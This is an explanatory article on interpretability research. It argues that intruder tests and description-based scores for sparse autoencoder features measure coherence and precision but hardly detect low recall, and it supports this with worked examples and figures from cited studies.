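# Precision without recall: what intruder tests miss about sparse autoencoder features

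## What are precision and recall for a sparse autoencoder feature?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites that activity as a combination of features from a large dictionary, with only a few features active at a time. Many features seem to stand for a concept a person can name, such as text in Arabic script or mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Precision and recall measure how well a feature matches its concept. Precision is the share of the feature's firings in which the concept is present, and recall is the share of the concept's appearances in which the feature fires.

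A feature can have high precision and low recall, or the reverse. Most of the usual ways of judging a feature, including the intruder test, in which a judge must pick the one example on which the feature does not fire, start with a sample of texts on which it does. Such a sample gives good evidence about precision but almost none about recall.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it has a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector. In some parts of the model, each number is the output of one neuron. The obvious way to understand the model would be to work out what each neuron responds to.

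A single neuron's activity usually doesn't reveal what a text contains. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small one-layer model that responds to Korean text, academic citations, HTTP requests and English dialogue. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. An observer who sees it active can't tell which of these four unrelated kinds of text triggered it.

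Superposition is one suspected cause of polysemantic neurons. The hypothesis is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, a weighted mix of neurons. The directions overlap a little, but this seldom does much harm because any one concept is absent from most texts. Superposition is probably not the whole explanation, since Bricken and colleagues also trained models in which it could not occur and still got polysemantic neurons. But if concepts do lie along directions, researchers want to find those directions, and an SAE lets them search without knowing the concepts in advance.

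### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes the activation vector $x$ for one token and computes an activation for every feature in the dictionary:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

Each feature has its own row of weights in $W_{\text{enc}}$ and its own offset in $b_{\text{enc}}$, which together turn $x$ into a single number. The function $\sigma$ then applies a threshold. In *Gemma Scope 2*, Google's open collection of SAEs (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), each feature has its own threshold, learned during training. A number above the threshold passes through unchanged, and anything else becomes zero. Older SAEs mostly use a threshold of zero. A feature fires on a token when its activation there is above zero, so one can think of the encoder as a row of yes-or-no classifiers that also give a strength when the answer is yes.

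The decoder rebuilds the original vector as a weighted sum of directions:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is feature $i$'s direction. Features with zero activation contribute nothing, so if only two features fire on a token, with activations 4 and 0.5, the reconstruction is the fixed offset $b_{\text{dec}}$ plus 4 times the first feature's direction plus 0.5 times the second's.

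Training adjusts both halves to make the following loss small, on average, over billions of tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, the number of features that fire multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ that the researcher picks. Other designs instead penalise the summed size of the activations, as Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) did in *Scaling Monosemanticity* with Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. A third design keeps the $K$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero.

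No term in this loss refers to a concept. Each extra firing adds $\lambda$ to the loss, so it lowers the total only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than $\lambda$. Training pushes a feature to stay silent on some cases that a person would expect it to cover if that makes the total lower. One result is feature absorption, where a more specific feature takes over some of a general feature's cases.

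Most of the measurements in this field depend on two settings of an SAE, its width and its L0. Width is the number of features in the dictionary. L0 is the average number of features active on one input, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. The single-layer SAEs of McDougall and colleagues have widths from about 16,000 to a million and L0s from 10 to 150. At a width of 16,384 and an L0 of 50, about 0.3% of the features fire on a typical token. Templeton and colleagues used up to 34 million features, and fewer than 300 were active per token on average.

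Researchers don't agree on what to call an SAE's units. In *Gemma Scope*, the first release of Google's SAE collection, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) call them "latents" and keep "feature" for the concepts that the language model may represent. Earlier papers used "feature" for both. The distinction is useful because a latent can fail to fully match the concept it seems to track, even when the model represents that concept well.

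### How a feature gets its label

Training produces numbered features without names. To name one, someone runs a large body of text through the model, collects the passages on which the feature is most active, and looks for what they have in common. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives two easy examples. A feature that fires on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" gets the label mathematics, and one that fires on "freind", "adress" and "recieve" gets the label typos. Templeton and colleagues show passages from the 20 texts with the strongest activations for each feature they present in detail.

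Nobody can label a whole SAE by hand, so language models now write most labels. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3.1 70B write a short description of each feature from 40 passages, each 32 tokens long with the active tokens marked. They put the cost at 200 dollars for a million features.

The choice of passages affects the description. When Paulo and colleagues used only the strongest activations, they often got specific descriptions that fit those passages but not the feature's weaker firings. When they sampled evenly across all activation strengths, some descriptions became too broad to be useful. Both methods use only passages on which the feature fired.

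Recall is hard to judge from activating examples. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) points out that reading them "tells us what a feature does but not what it fails to do". The paper's example is a feature whose top texts are all harmful requests. It will get the label "harmful requests" whether it fires on every harmful request or only on some odd subset of them. If it fires only on a subset, a researcher who studies the feature learns how the model handles that subset, but may easily believe that the finding covers all harmful requests.

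### Counting hits and misses

Suppose a feature is labeled "mentions a volcano". Someone checks 10,000 texts by hand and finds that 100 of them mention a volcano. The feature fires on 40 of the texts, and 38 of those mention a volcano.

| | Concept present | Concept absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 38 | 2 | 40 |
| Feature silent | 62 | 9,898 | 9,960 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

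Precision comes from the top row and recall from the left-hand column:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{38}{40} = 0.95 \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{38}{100} = 0.38$$

Papers often combine the two in the F1 score, their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.95 \times 0.38}{0.95 + 0.38} \approx 0.54$$

The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two numbers than their ordinary average, which is about 0.67 here. Accuracy would be a poor substitute because a feature that never fired would be right on 99% of the texts, compared with 99.4% for this feature.

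A reader who sees only the 40 firing texts can work out the feature's precision but not its recall. Volcanoes appear in 38 of the texts, so precision is 0.95. Recall could be almost any value, because it also depends on how many volcano texts the feature missed. Recall would be 1 if the collection held only those 38 volcano texts, but 0.01 if it held 3,800. The 40 texts and the label would be the same in both cases.

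A little algebra shows which piece is missing:

$$\text{recall} = \text{precision} \times \frac{\text{texts on which the feature fires}}{\text{texts that contain the concept}}$$

With the numbers above, recall is 0.95 × 40/100 = 0.38. The reader can estimate the precision and a computer can count the firings, but finding the number of texts that contain the concept requires searching the texts where the feature does not fire. This is slow when the concept is rare. The 62 missed texts are among 9,960 where the feature does not fire, about one in 160, so a reader who picked 40 of those 9,960 at random would most likely find none of the missed texts.

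A few concepts are easier to check because a computer can recognise them without consulting the feature. Bricken and colleagues examined a feature for one of these, Arabic script, which can be identified from character codes. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in their data and 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires, so the feature's precision over all firings is 81%. Precision rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5. The same check also found misses. In a random sample, the feature did not fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different Arabic feature fired on exactly those five. The paper reports a correlation of 0.74 between the feature's activity and the computer's score for Arabic script, but a correlation combines false alarms with misses, so recall cannot be calculated from it.

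Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) point out in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* that a unit with high precision but low recall may represent something narrower than the concept under test, such as French nouns when the researcher was looking for French. Low precision with high recall suggests that the unit represents something broader than the concept or responds to several unrelated things.

### Specificity, sensitivity and other names

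Different papers use the same words to mean different things, and "specificity" is the most confusing case. Bricken and colleagues and Templeton and colleagues call a feature specific if the concept is usually present when the feature is on, which is precision. In medicine, specificity is the share of people without a condition who test negative, as *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* explains, and precision is called positive predictive value.

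Medical specificity is the share of concept-free texts on which a feature does not fire. For the volcano feature, it is 9,898 out of 9,900, or 0.9998. When a concept is rare, this number nearly always makes the feature look better than it is. A feature that fired on 40 texts, none of which contained the concept, would have a precision of zero but still have a medical specificity of 0.996.

"Sensitivity" is a less confusing term, because it means recall both in medicine and in Anthropic's papers. Tian and colleagues define it slightly differently, as the probability that a feature fires on texts similar to its activating examples, so they can measure it without first writing down a concept. Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity harder to measure than specificity, partly because it is difficult to produce texts about a concept in an unbiased way, and left most of the question to later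 work.

Paulo and colleagues use precision and recall to score the written description of a feature rather than the feature itself. They have a language model use the description to predict which texts activate the feature, then compare those predictions with the feature's actual activations. A narrow enough description can score perfectly on both measures even if the feature misses most cases of the broader concept a person had in mind.

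### Linear probes and k-sparse probes

Low recall is only interesting if the concept is present in the model's activations, and the standard way to check is with a linear probe. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activation vector. Researchers train it on examples labelled for one concept. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare probes to thermometers because they take a reading at some point in the network without changing it.

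A k-sparse probe is a linear probe that may use only $k$ units. Gurnee and colleagues developed the method for neurons, but it applies directly to SAE features. With $k = 1$, the probe uses the single feature that best predicts the concept, and raising $k$ shows how much additional features improve the prediction.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, used probes to measure the precision and recall of real features. Their concepts were the 26 possible first letters of English words, for which the correct answer is always known. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the activations of Google's model Gemma 2 2B and selected the SAE feature whose encoder weights were closest in direction to the probe's. No SAE in the Gemma Scope collection matched the probes' F1 scores. L0 strongly affected the kind of error. SAEs with a low L0 tended to have first-letter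 features with high precision and low recall, while those with a high L0 tended towards the opposite. The results also varied between letters, and Chanin and colleagues warn against inferring an ideal L0 from them.

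## What does an intruder test measure, and why can it not see missed cases?

Most SAE features have no ground-truth labels like those for first letters, and researchers usually don't know in advance which concepts to look for. An intruder test doesn't need such labels. The judge sees the intruder mixed in with several examples on which the feature fires. If those examples share something recognisable, the intruder is easy to spot, and nobody has to describe what they share.

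An intruder test measures coherence, or whether the texts a feature fires on have something in common. A short calculation shows that low recall barely affects the score.

### Word intrusion in topic models and word vectors

*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced the test before there were SAEs for language models. It was designed for topic models, which learn topics from a large collection of documents without any labels. Each topic assigns a probability to every word in the vocabulary. Most papers at the time printed a few topics and remarked that they looked meaningful, but Chang and colleagues wanted to measure this. They took a topic's five most probable words, added an intruder, shuffled the six and asked online workers which word was out of place. Most people pick apple from dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow, but they can only guess when the words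 are car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue and Zaire.

Chang and colleagues chose an intruder that had a low probability in the topic, so that it was unlikely to belong there, and a high probability in some other topic, so that workers wouldn't reject it just for being rare. The score was the share of workers who found the intruder. They call this share "model precision", but it is unrelated to the precision of a feature.

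One low-scoring topic had the words committee, legislation, proposal, republican and taxis. Seven of the eight workers picked "taxis", one of the topic's own words, instead of the actual intruder, which showed that "taxis" did not belong in the topic. The test could not have revealed words that the topic wrongly left out. If "senate" had been missing, for example, workers would have seen it only if it happened to come up as the intruder.

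Chang and colleagues also ran a test that starts from documents. Workers read the opening of an article and chose which of four topics didn't fit. The model had assigned three of the topics to the article but not the fourth, the intruder. A topic that the model had wrongly left out could mislead the workers, but again only if it was drawn as the intruder.

*SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017) used word intrusion to evaluate an early sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder took word vectors, which represent each word as a list of 300 numbers, and turned each into a list of 1,000 numbers that were mostly zero. For each of 300 randomly chosen positions in the new list, workers saw the four words with the highest values there and one intruder. The intruder ranked in the bottom half at that position but in the top tenth at another position. Workers found the intruder 68% of the time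 with the sparse versions of one set of word vectors and 75% with those of another. With the original vectors, they found it 23% and 26% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing.

Researchers who study vision networks use a two-choice version of the test. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people images that strongly activate one unit and asked which of two new images would also activate it. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran this test on 767 units from nine models and found that people chose correctly about 80% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Some of those correct answers may come from ruling out the wrong image without understanding the unit. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the strongly activating reference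 images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which reveal little about the unit, and people still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for one network and 53.6% for another.

### The test for SAE features

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, adapted word intrusion to SAEs so they could score features without written descriptions. Most earlier scores relied on such descriptions, so a clumsy one could make a good feature look bad. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a small open language model, keeping the 32 largest activations on each token.

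To build a trial, Paulo and Belrose rank a feature's activations by strength, divide them into ten equal groups (deciles) and pick one decile at random. They draw four texts of 32 tokens each from that decile and highlight the tokens on which the feature fires. The fifth text, the intruder, comes from a pool of texts on which other features fire but this one does not. Since the feature fires on none of the intruder's tokens, they highlight random ones, about as many as in the other four texts. The judge sees the five texts as a numbered list and tries to identify the intruder. A feature's score is the judge's accuracy averaged over the deciles, and random guessing gives 20%.

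Paulo and Belrose were the human judges for 56 features. They found the intruder 65% of the time on average and 78% in the top decile. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. They usually gave each feature only 10 to 20 trials, so each feature's score is imprecise, with a standard error of about 12 percentage points for 15 trials at 65% accuracy.

A language model can judge in place of humans. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 50 trials per feature, ranked the 56 features much as the humans did (a Spearman correlation of 0.85), though it mostly gave them lower scores. The two human judges' scores had a correlation of 0.87 with each other on a set of 40 features. The choice of model matters, since Llama 3.1 8B found the intruder only 27% of the time.

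Accuracy fell in the weaker deciles but stayed well above chance. Paulo and Belrose's score improves on SPINE's version, which used only the four top words, because it covers the full range of a feature's activations, from barely active to strongest. But it still covers only activations, since all four positive examples in every trial are texts on which the feature fired.

### Missed cases can enter only as intruders

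The feature does not activate on a missed case, so that text can never be one of the four positive examples. It can affect the score only if it is chosen as the intruder, and how often that happens depends on how common the concept is.

Suppose a feature has perfect precision. Let $p$ be the base rate, the share of all texts that contain the concept, and let $r$ be the feature's recall. The feature fires on a share $pr$ of all texts and is silent on the remaining $1 - pr$. The texts it misses make up a share $p(1-r)$. If the intruder is a random silent text, the probability that it contains the concept is

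$$q = \frac{p(1-r)}{1-pr}$$

With a base rate of 1% and a recall of 20%, this is 0.008/0.998, or about 0.8%. If the concept is volcanoes, the feature misses four out of five texts that mention a volcano, but only about one in 125 intruders mentions one.

Now suppose the judge is perfect and always finds the intruder when it is the only text without the concept. When the intruder does contain the concept, all five texts look alike and the judge has to guess, with one chance in five of being right. The expected score is

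$$1 - \tfrac{4}{5}\,q \approx 0.994$$

A feature with perfect recall would score 100%, so missing 80% of the cases lowers the score by only 0.6 percentage points. Fifty trials are too few to detect this difference. The feature with 20% recall has a 72% chance of producing no errors in 50 trials, and it would take about 470 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing an error. Real judges also make mistakes for other reasons, which would hide a gap of this size.

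The same formula gives the expected score of a perfect judge for other base rates and levels of recall:

| Share of texts with the concept | Recall 100% | Recall 50% | Recall 20% | Recall 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 99.6% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| 10% | 100% | 95.8% | 93.5% | 92.1% |
| 50% | 100% | 73.3% | 64.4% | 60.2% |

Low recall noticeably lowers the score only when the concept is very common, such as the presence of a comma. For a concept found in 1% of texts, a feature that detects one case in a hundred loses less than a point.

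Precision affects the score far more than recall does. Suppose a feature has perfect recall and 95% precision, so one in twenty of its firings is unrelated to the concept. Each trial uses four firings, so about 19% of trials include at least one unrelated firing. In those trials, the judge sees two or more texts without the concept and has to guess which is the intruder. The expected score is about 90.5%. Losing five points of precision therefore lowers the score by more than nine points, while losing 80 points of recall lowers it by 0.6.

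This calculation assumes that the intruder is drawn at random from all texts on which the feature does not fire. Paulo and Belrose require that other features fire on it, but with up to 32 features active on every token, this requirement excludes almost no texts. Their highlighting probably makes the gap even smaller. When a missed volcano text becomes the intruder, the highlights fall on random words instead of "lava" or "eruption", so an attentive judge may still pick it out and be marked correct.

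### High scores with low recall in a protein model

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, used the same design on Boltz-1, an open model that predicts the structure of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, so their judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared stretches of 33 amino acids instead of texts, which Paulo and Belrose's judge compared. They counted a feature as interpretable if the judge's accuracy was at least 0.5, and 17 of 141 features passed. This threshold was strict, since 61 of the features beat chance by an ordinary statistical test.

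For each position in a protein, the amino acid is known. Jedryszek and Crook could therefore work out precision and recall for each feature, taking the amino acid on which it fires most often as the concept. These are six of the 17 features that passed:

| Amino acid | Precision | Recall | Recall at a lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tryptophan | 1.00 | 0.977 | 1.00 |
| Proline | 1.00 | 0.865 | 1.00 |
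| Cysteine | 1.00 | 0.256 | 0.68 |
| Tyrosine | 1.00 | 0.044 | 0.75 |
| Leucine | 1.00 | 0.027 | 0.28 |
| Glutamate | 1.00 | 0.004 | 0.04 |

All six had a precision of 1.00 to two decimal places, but their recall ranged from 0.4% to 98%. Of the 17 features that passed, 14 had a recall below 10%.

The numbers are low partly because Jedryszek and Crook count a feature as firing only when its activation reaches 60% of its maximum. The last column uses a 30% threshold, at which the tyrosine feature catches three quarters of all tyrosines, but the glutamate feature still misses 96% of glutamates. Lowering the threshold can also sharply reduce precision. At a 15% threshold, a glutamine feature fires on half of all glutamines, but only 8% of its firings are on glutamine.

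A low recall for an amino acid is not necessarily a defect. One feature that passed the intruder test fires on 0.3% of histidines. It is useful mainly because it picks out the histidine in the HRD motif, a three-amino-acid sequence found in a family of enzymes. The proteins in the study contain 23 of these motifs and the feature fires on nine, so its recall for the motif is 39%. Neither recall figure can be worked out from the intruder score. Jedryszek and Crook write that "nothing in the task checks whether a latent is silent" on other amino acids of the same type.

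### When the misses follow a pattern

The calculation above assumes that cases are missed at random. If a feature misses a whole class of cases, the remaining ones have more in common. For example, a volcano feature might fire on news reports of eruptions but not on geology textbooks, travel guides or myths. Its four positive examples would share a style and vocabulary as well as a subject, so the intruder should be easier to spot. Even a travel guide's passage about Vesuvius would look out of place among four news reports. The feature could therefore score higher than one that fires on every mention of a volcano.

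This happens only if the judge notices the narrower pattern, and judges sometimes don't. Chang and colleagues suggest that topics became less useful to people as they became more fine-grained. In the Boltz-1 study, scores rose with recall. Jedryszek and Crook found a rank correlation of 0.77 between the judge's accuracy and recall across 25 features that fire mostly on one amino acid, with recall measured for that amino acid.

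To check whether the judge's correlation with recall meant that the test could detect missed cases, Jedryszek and Crook compared the judge with a mechanical rule. The rule picks the intruder by comparing the highlighted amino acids and has no information about where a feature doesn't fire. Its accuracy rose with recall almost as much as the judge's, with a correlation of 0.72. Part of the explanation seems to be that features with high recall also fire more cleanly in the weaker deciles, so their examples look more alike. This accounts for most of the rule's correlation with recall but less of the judge's, and Jedryszek and Crook say they can't fully explain the rest. A high score may therefore accompany high recall in some sets of features, but as a side effect of cleaner examples.

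### When the intruder shares the concept

One might try to remove the blind spot by choosing intruders that contain the concept. Some designs already use related intruders. *CRAFT* (2022), a method for finding concepts in image classifiers, included a test whose intruder came from a different concept but the same class of images. Jedryszek and Crook recommend using intruders with the same amino acid to test whether a judge can recognise the amino acid's context.

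In 150 of the trials, the most common highlighted amino acid in the intruder happened to be the same as in the other four examples. The judge identified the intruder in 15% of these trials, compared with 35% of the other trials for the same features. Guessing would give 20%, so the judge did no better than chance when the amino acids matched.

Such a drop does not show that recall is low. Suppose every intruder for the volcano feature mentions a volcano. If the feature misses volcano texts at random, the judge cannot tell which of the five texts is the intruder and scores about 20%. A feature that fires on random, unrelated texts would also score about 20%, so someone who sees only the score would conclude that the volcano feature is incoherent, when it is precise but incomplete. If the feature instead has equally low recall but fires only on news reports about volcanoes, a careful judge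 may still score close to 100%, because the travel guide stands out among the news reports.

Chang and colleagues ran into a mild form of this problem with one of their topic models, which was designed to find correlated topics. Its topics scored worst with human judges. The researchers suspected that some intruders had come from closely related topics, which would make them harder to spot without making the topics any less coherent.

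Collecting matched intruders would reveal the feature's recall without using the judge, because a researcher who has searched for the concept in texts where the feature was inactive can count the cases it missed.

### Coherence is weaker than precision

A high intruder score shows that, within the deciles sampled, the texts on which a feature fires resemble one another closely enough for the judge to tell them from a text on which it doesn't fire. That is good evidence of coherence, but coherence is weaker than precision, which requires a concept fixed in advance.

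Templeton and colleagues measured precision more directly. They began with a stated concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and had Claude 3 Opus grade how well the concept fitted the text for about 1,000 activations of the feature. The Golden Gate Bridge feature seems to fire weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, and these activations lower its precision as a feature for the bridge. They might not lower its score in an intruder test like Paulo and Belrose's, because all four examples in a trial come from the same decile. Four strong examples would all mention the bridge and four weak ones might all mention San Francisco landmarks, so the intruder would be easy to find in both trials.

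Paulo and Belrose looked for changes of this sort with a variant in which the feature fires on all five texts, but one comes from a different activation decile. When four texts came from the strongest decile and one from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B identified the weakest one 51% of the time. If most features represented a single concept that is either present or absent, it should have done little better than chance, which is 20%. So the texts on which a feature fires weakly often differ visibly from those on which it fires strongly. The variant cannot detect missed cases because it includes no texts on which the feature does not fire.

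Even a feature with two unrelated meanings can get a good score. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles. Suppose each accounts for half of the feature's firings, and the judge groups the five texts by topic and looks for one that matches no other.

- In one trial out of eight, all four examples are about the same thing and the intruder is obvious.
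- In three out of eight, there are two of each, and the intruder is still the only text without a partner.
- In the remaining half, the split is three to one. Two texts have no partner, and the judge has to guess between them.

The expected score is 1/8 + 3/8 + 1/4, or 0.75. That is well above the threshold of 0.5 in the Boltz-1 study, although the feature's precision is only 50% for either concept.

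The score also depends on what the judge can detect. In the Boltz-1 study, the mechanical rule that compares highlighted amino acids was 36% accurate, compared with 34% for the language model, and it passed 16 of the same 17 features. Those features are coherent in that each tends to fire on the same amino acid, but their scores are little evidence that the judge detected anything about the protein's structure or function.

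Low scores also need caution. When Jedryszek and Crook limited the judge's answers to 16 tokens, its accuracy on 20 features known to track single amino acids was 17%, no better than guessing. With 512 tokens it was 97%. Highlighting can inflate scores. When they placed the intruder's highlights at random, a program given only the highlight positions found the intruder 80% of the time, because the real examples were all centred on a firing amino acid. They avoided this by copying a real pattern of highlights onto the intruder. Paulo and Belrose used random highlights, but how much this helped their judges depends on where the firing tokens fell in each text.

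Better judges and cleaner trials would make the test a more reliable measure of coherence, but it still would not measure recall. The usual definition of a good feature also omits recall. Researchers built SAEs to find monosemantic features, and Zhang and Wang define monosemanticity by whether the inputs that strongly activate a feature share a coherent property. Inputs that don't activate the feature have no effect on whether it meets this definition, so a feature can meet it perfectly and still miss 99% of the cases a person would expect it to cover.

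## Do tests based on written descriptions catch the missed cases?

Most published scores for SAE features come from tests that use a written description of the feature, such as "mentions a volcano". A researcher could look for texts that fit the description and check whether the feature fires on them. In most of these tests, though, the researcher first sorts texts by whether the feature fired, and then a judge, usually a language model, tries to reproduce the sorting from the description alone.

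### Detection

In a detection test, the judge reads the description and predicts whether the feature fires on each text. A missed case can lower the score, but only if the sample includes it. For example, if the description is "mentions a volcano" but the feature doesn't fire on a travel guide's paragraph about Vesuvius, the judge will wrongly predict that it does.

Paulo and colleagues score each feature on 100 texts where it fires, ten from each decile of activation strength, and 100 where it does not. They write that detection measures "both the precision and recall of the interpretation". These are scores for the description, whose precision is the feature's recall and whose recall is the feature's precision.

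The sample makes the feature's recall look far too high. The volcano feature from the earlier example has a precision of 95% and a recall of 38%, so about 95 of the 100 firing texts mention a volcano. Only 62 in 9,960 silent texts do, so the 100 silent texts contain 0.6 missed cases on average. If the judge applies the description perfectly, the feature seems to fire on 95 of every 95.6 volcano texts, or more than 99%. The judge's accuracy is then 97.2%, compared with 97.5% if the feature missed nothing.

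Correcting for the sampling isn't much use, because a single text can change the estimated recall from 100% to 28%. The full collection has 249 silent texts for every firing one, so each missed case in the sample should count 249 times. In the 54% of such samples that contain no missed case, the corrected recall is 100%. With one missed case, it is 95/(95 + 249), or 28%.

Real features are usually rarer than this one. Paulo and colleagues say a typical feature fires on fewer than 0.01% of texts. If a feature that rare had the same precision and recall, a random sample of 100 silent texts would include a missed case at most about 1.5% of the time.

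Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a widely used set of eight evaluations, use a much smaller sample. Each feature gets 14 texts:

- 10 random texts
- 2 texts with the strongest activations
- 2 texts drawn with a probability proportional to their activation

For the volcano feature, the ten random texts include a missed case about 6% of the time. When they do, the judge gets one answer in 14 wrong, so the misses lower the feature's score by 0.4 percentage points on average. Karvonen and colleagues also include tests that start from labelled concepts, which can detect misses that this test can't.

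A better choice of silent texts helps somewhat. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses 50 random silent texts per feature and adds up to 50 on which a feature with a similar direction fires. The added texts are more likely to contain missed cases. For example, when the Arabic script feature missed the prefix "al-", another Arabic feature fired on it. In 2024, the research group EleutherAI had tried taking counterexamples from similar features because it considered random ones "a weak signal for precision", meaning the description's precision. A low score on these harder texts is still difficult to interpret, because the feature may be missing cases or the description may be too vague to separate two neighbouring concepts. The score also can't be converted into recall without knowing how many of the concept's appearances fall among the harder texts.

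### Fuzzing

Fuzzing is detection at the token level. The judge sees texts with some tokens marked and says whether the marked tokens fit the description. The marks show where the feature fired, except in texts where it didn't fire, where a program places them more or less at random.

This makes missed cases even harder to see. Suppose the paragraph about Vesuvius is sampled, with marks on "ticket" and "the". The judge says these words don't fit "mentions a volcano", and this counts as correct because the feature didn't fire. The miss lowers the score only if a mark falls on a word like "Vesuvius". EleutherAI's original version used only texts on which the feature fired, fifty with correct marks and twenty with wrong ones, so a miss could affect the score only if it was on a word within those texts.

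A fuzzing score may not even be a good measure of the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined the scores that Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, stores for 500 random features of GPT-2 small. Each run had 20 firing texts and 5 silent ones. Nearly all the firing texts were cut so that the strongest activation fell on the middle token. A rule that ignores the description and answers yes whenever the middle token is marked reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on firing and silent texts) of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language-model judges. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the site's code. But a rule that only counts the marks, and so depends less on that reconstruction, still reached 0.969.

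The judges may not have used this shortcut, since they rarely agreed with the middle-token rule in the few items where it gave the wrong answer. But a program could get a near-perfect score on these items by applying the rule, without any information about volcanoes, whether the feature missed none of the volcano texts or most of them.

### Scores change with the sample and the wording

Even if a few missed cases did reach the judge, their effect would be hard to tell from noise. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured how much scores depend on four choices unrelated to the SAE: the text collection, the random draw of examples, the language model that wrote the description, and the description's wording. They tested two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, on four measures, including detection and fuzzing. For every measure, these choices together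 explained more of the variation in scores than the SAE's design did.

Detection was the most stable of the four measures. When van der Ben and colleagues reworded the descriptions, 82% of the variance in detection scores on Pythia and 93% on Apertus still came from lasting differences between features. But when they drew new examples, those shares fell to 18% and 7%. The ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as they would by chance. Fuzzing scores were unstable even under rewording, with shares of 24% and 27%.

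Some of the variation between text collections may be real, since a feature for computer code should behave differently on Wikipedia, but that can't explain the variation between random draws from the same collection. With this much noise, nobody would notice the 0.3 points that the volcano feature loses in detection. Averaging over many draws would reduce the noise, but the average would still hardly depend on recall.

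### Anthropic's contrastive and sort evaluations

Anthropic researchers Lindsey, Cunningham and Conerly (2024) designed a test with missed cases in mind, described in *Circuits Updates*. They had noticed that a feature often fires on one text but not on another that seems to fit equally well. Their example is a "flower" feature that fires on a description of one kind of flower but not another. Their contrastive evaluation measures how often such problems occur.

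A language model receives a concept from a long list that includes photosynthesis, sarcasm and cake recipes. It writes one sentence that involves the concept and another that is as similar as possible but leaves the concept out. The judge then sees both sentences, along with examples that activate a feature, and predicts which sentence activates it. The judge gets no written description, so it has to work out the concept from the examples. It is told that exactly one of the two sentences activates the feature.

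A pair isn't scored if the feature fires on neither sentence, which excludes many of the missed cases. For example, if only one sentence mentions a rose and the flower feature misses it, the pair is dropped. A miss can count only when both sentences contain the feature's concept. Suppose the model wrote a pair for sarcasm, and both the sarcastic and the sincere sentence mention a rose. If the flower feature fires on only one of them, the judge has no good reason to prefer either and will be wrong about half the time. But if the feature misses every rose, roses never affect its score. The evaluation can therefore expose a feature that treats two nearly identical sentences differently, but not one that consistently fails to fire on a whole class of cases.

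In the sort evaluation, the judge sees the strongest examples for two features, plus another text, and decides which feature that text activates. A missed case can affect the result if the other feature fires on it. For example, given a general Arabic feature and a narrower one, the judge might assign a text containing "al-" to the general feature when only the narrower one fires. Lindsey and colleagues wanted to know whether such closely related features could be told apart. However, the version Anthropic later used to compare SAEs picks the two features at random, and two random features seldom share a concept.

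The researchers chose which measures to keep partly by checking that scores improved as the SAE's loss fell. This check is reasonable if a lower loss means better features, as their earlier experiments had suggested. But the loss includes the sparsity penalty, so it can fall when a feature fails to activate on some of the cases it should detect. A measure sensitive to recall might well have failed the check.

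### Writing new texts from the description

A test can find missed cases more reliably if it starts with the concept. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested descriptions that GPT-4 had written for single neurons in GPT-2 XL. For each description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each into a sentence. The researchers then checked whether the neuron fired.

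Across 300 neurons, each neuron fired on an average of 64% of its sentences. This measures the neuron's recall for the described concept, although Huang and colleagues call it precision. One neuron with the description "days of the week" fired on a sentence about Wednesday but not on one about Thursday. Another, for colour words, fired on violet and pink but not magenta. A manual check found over 95% of the sentences valid.

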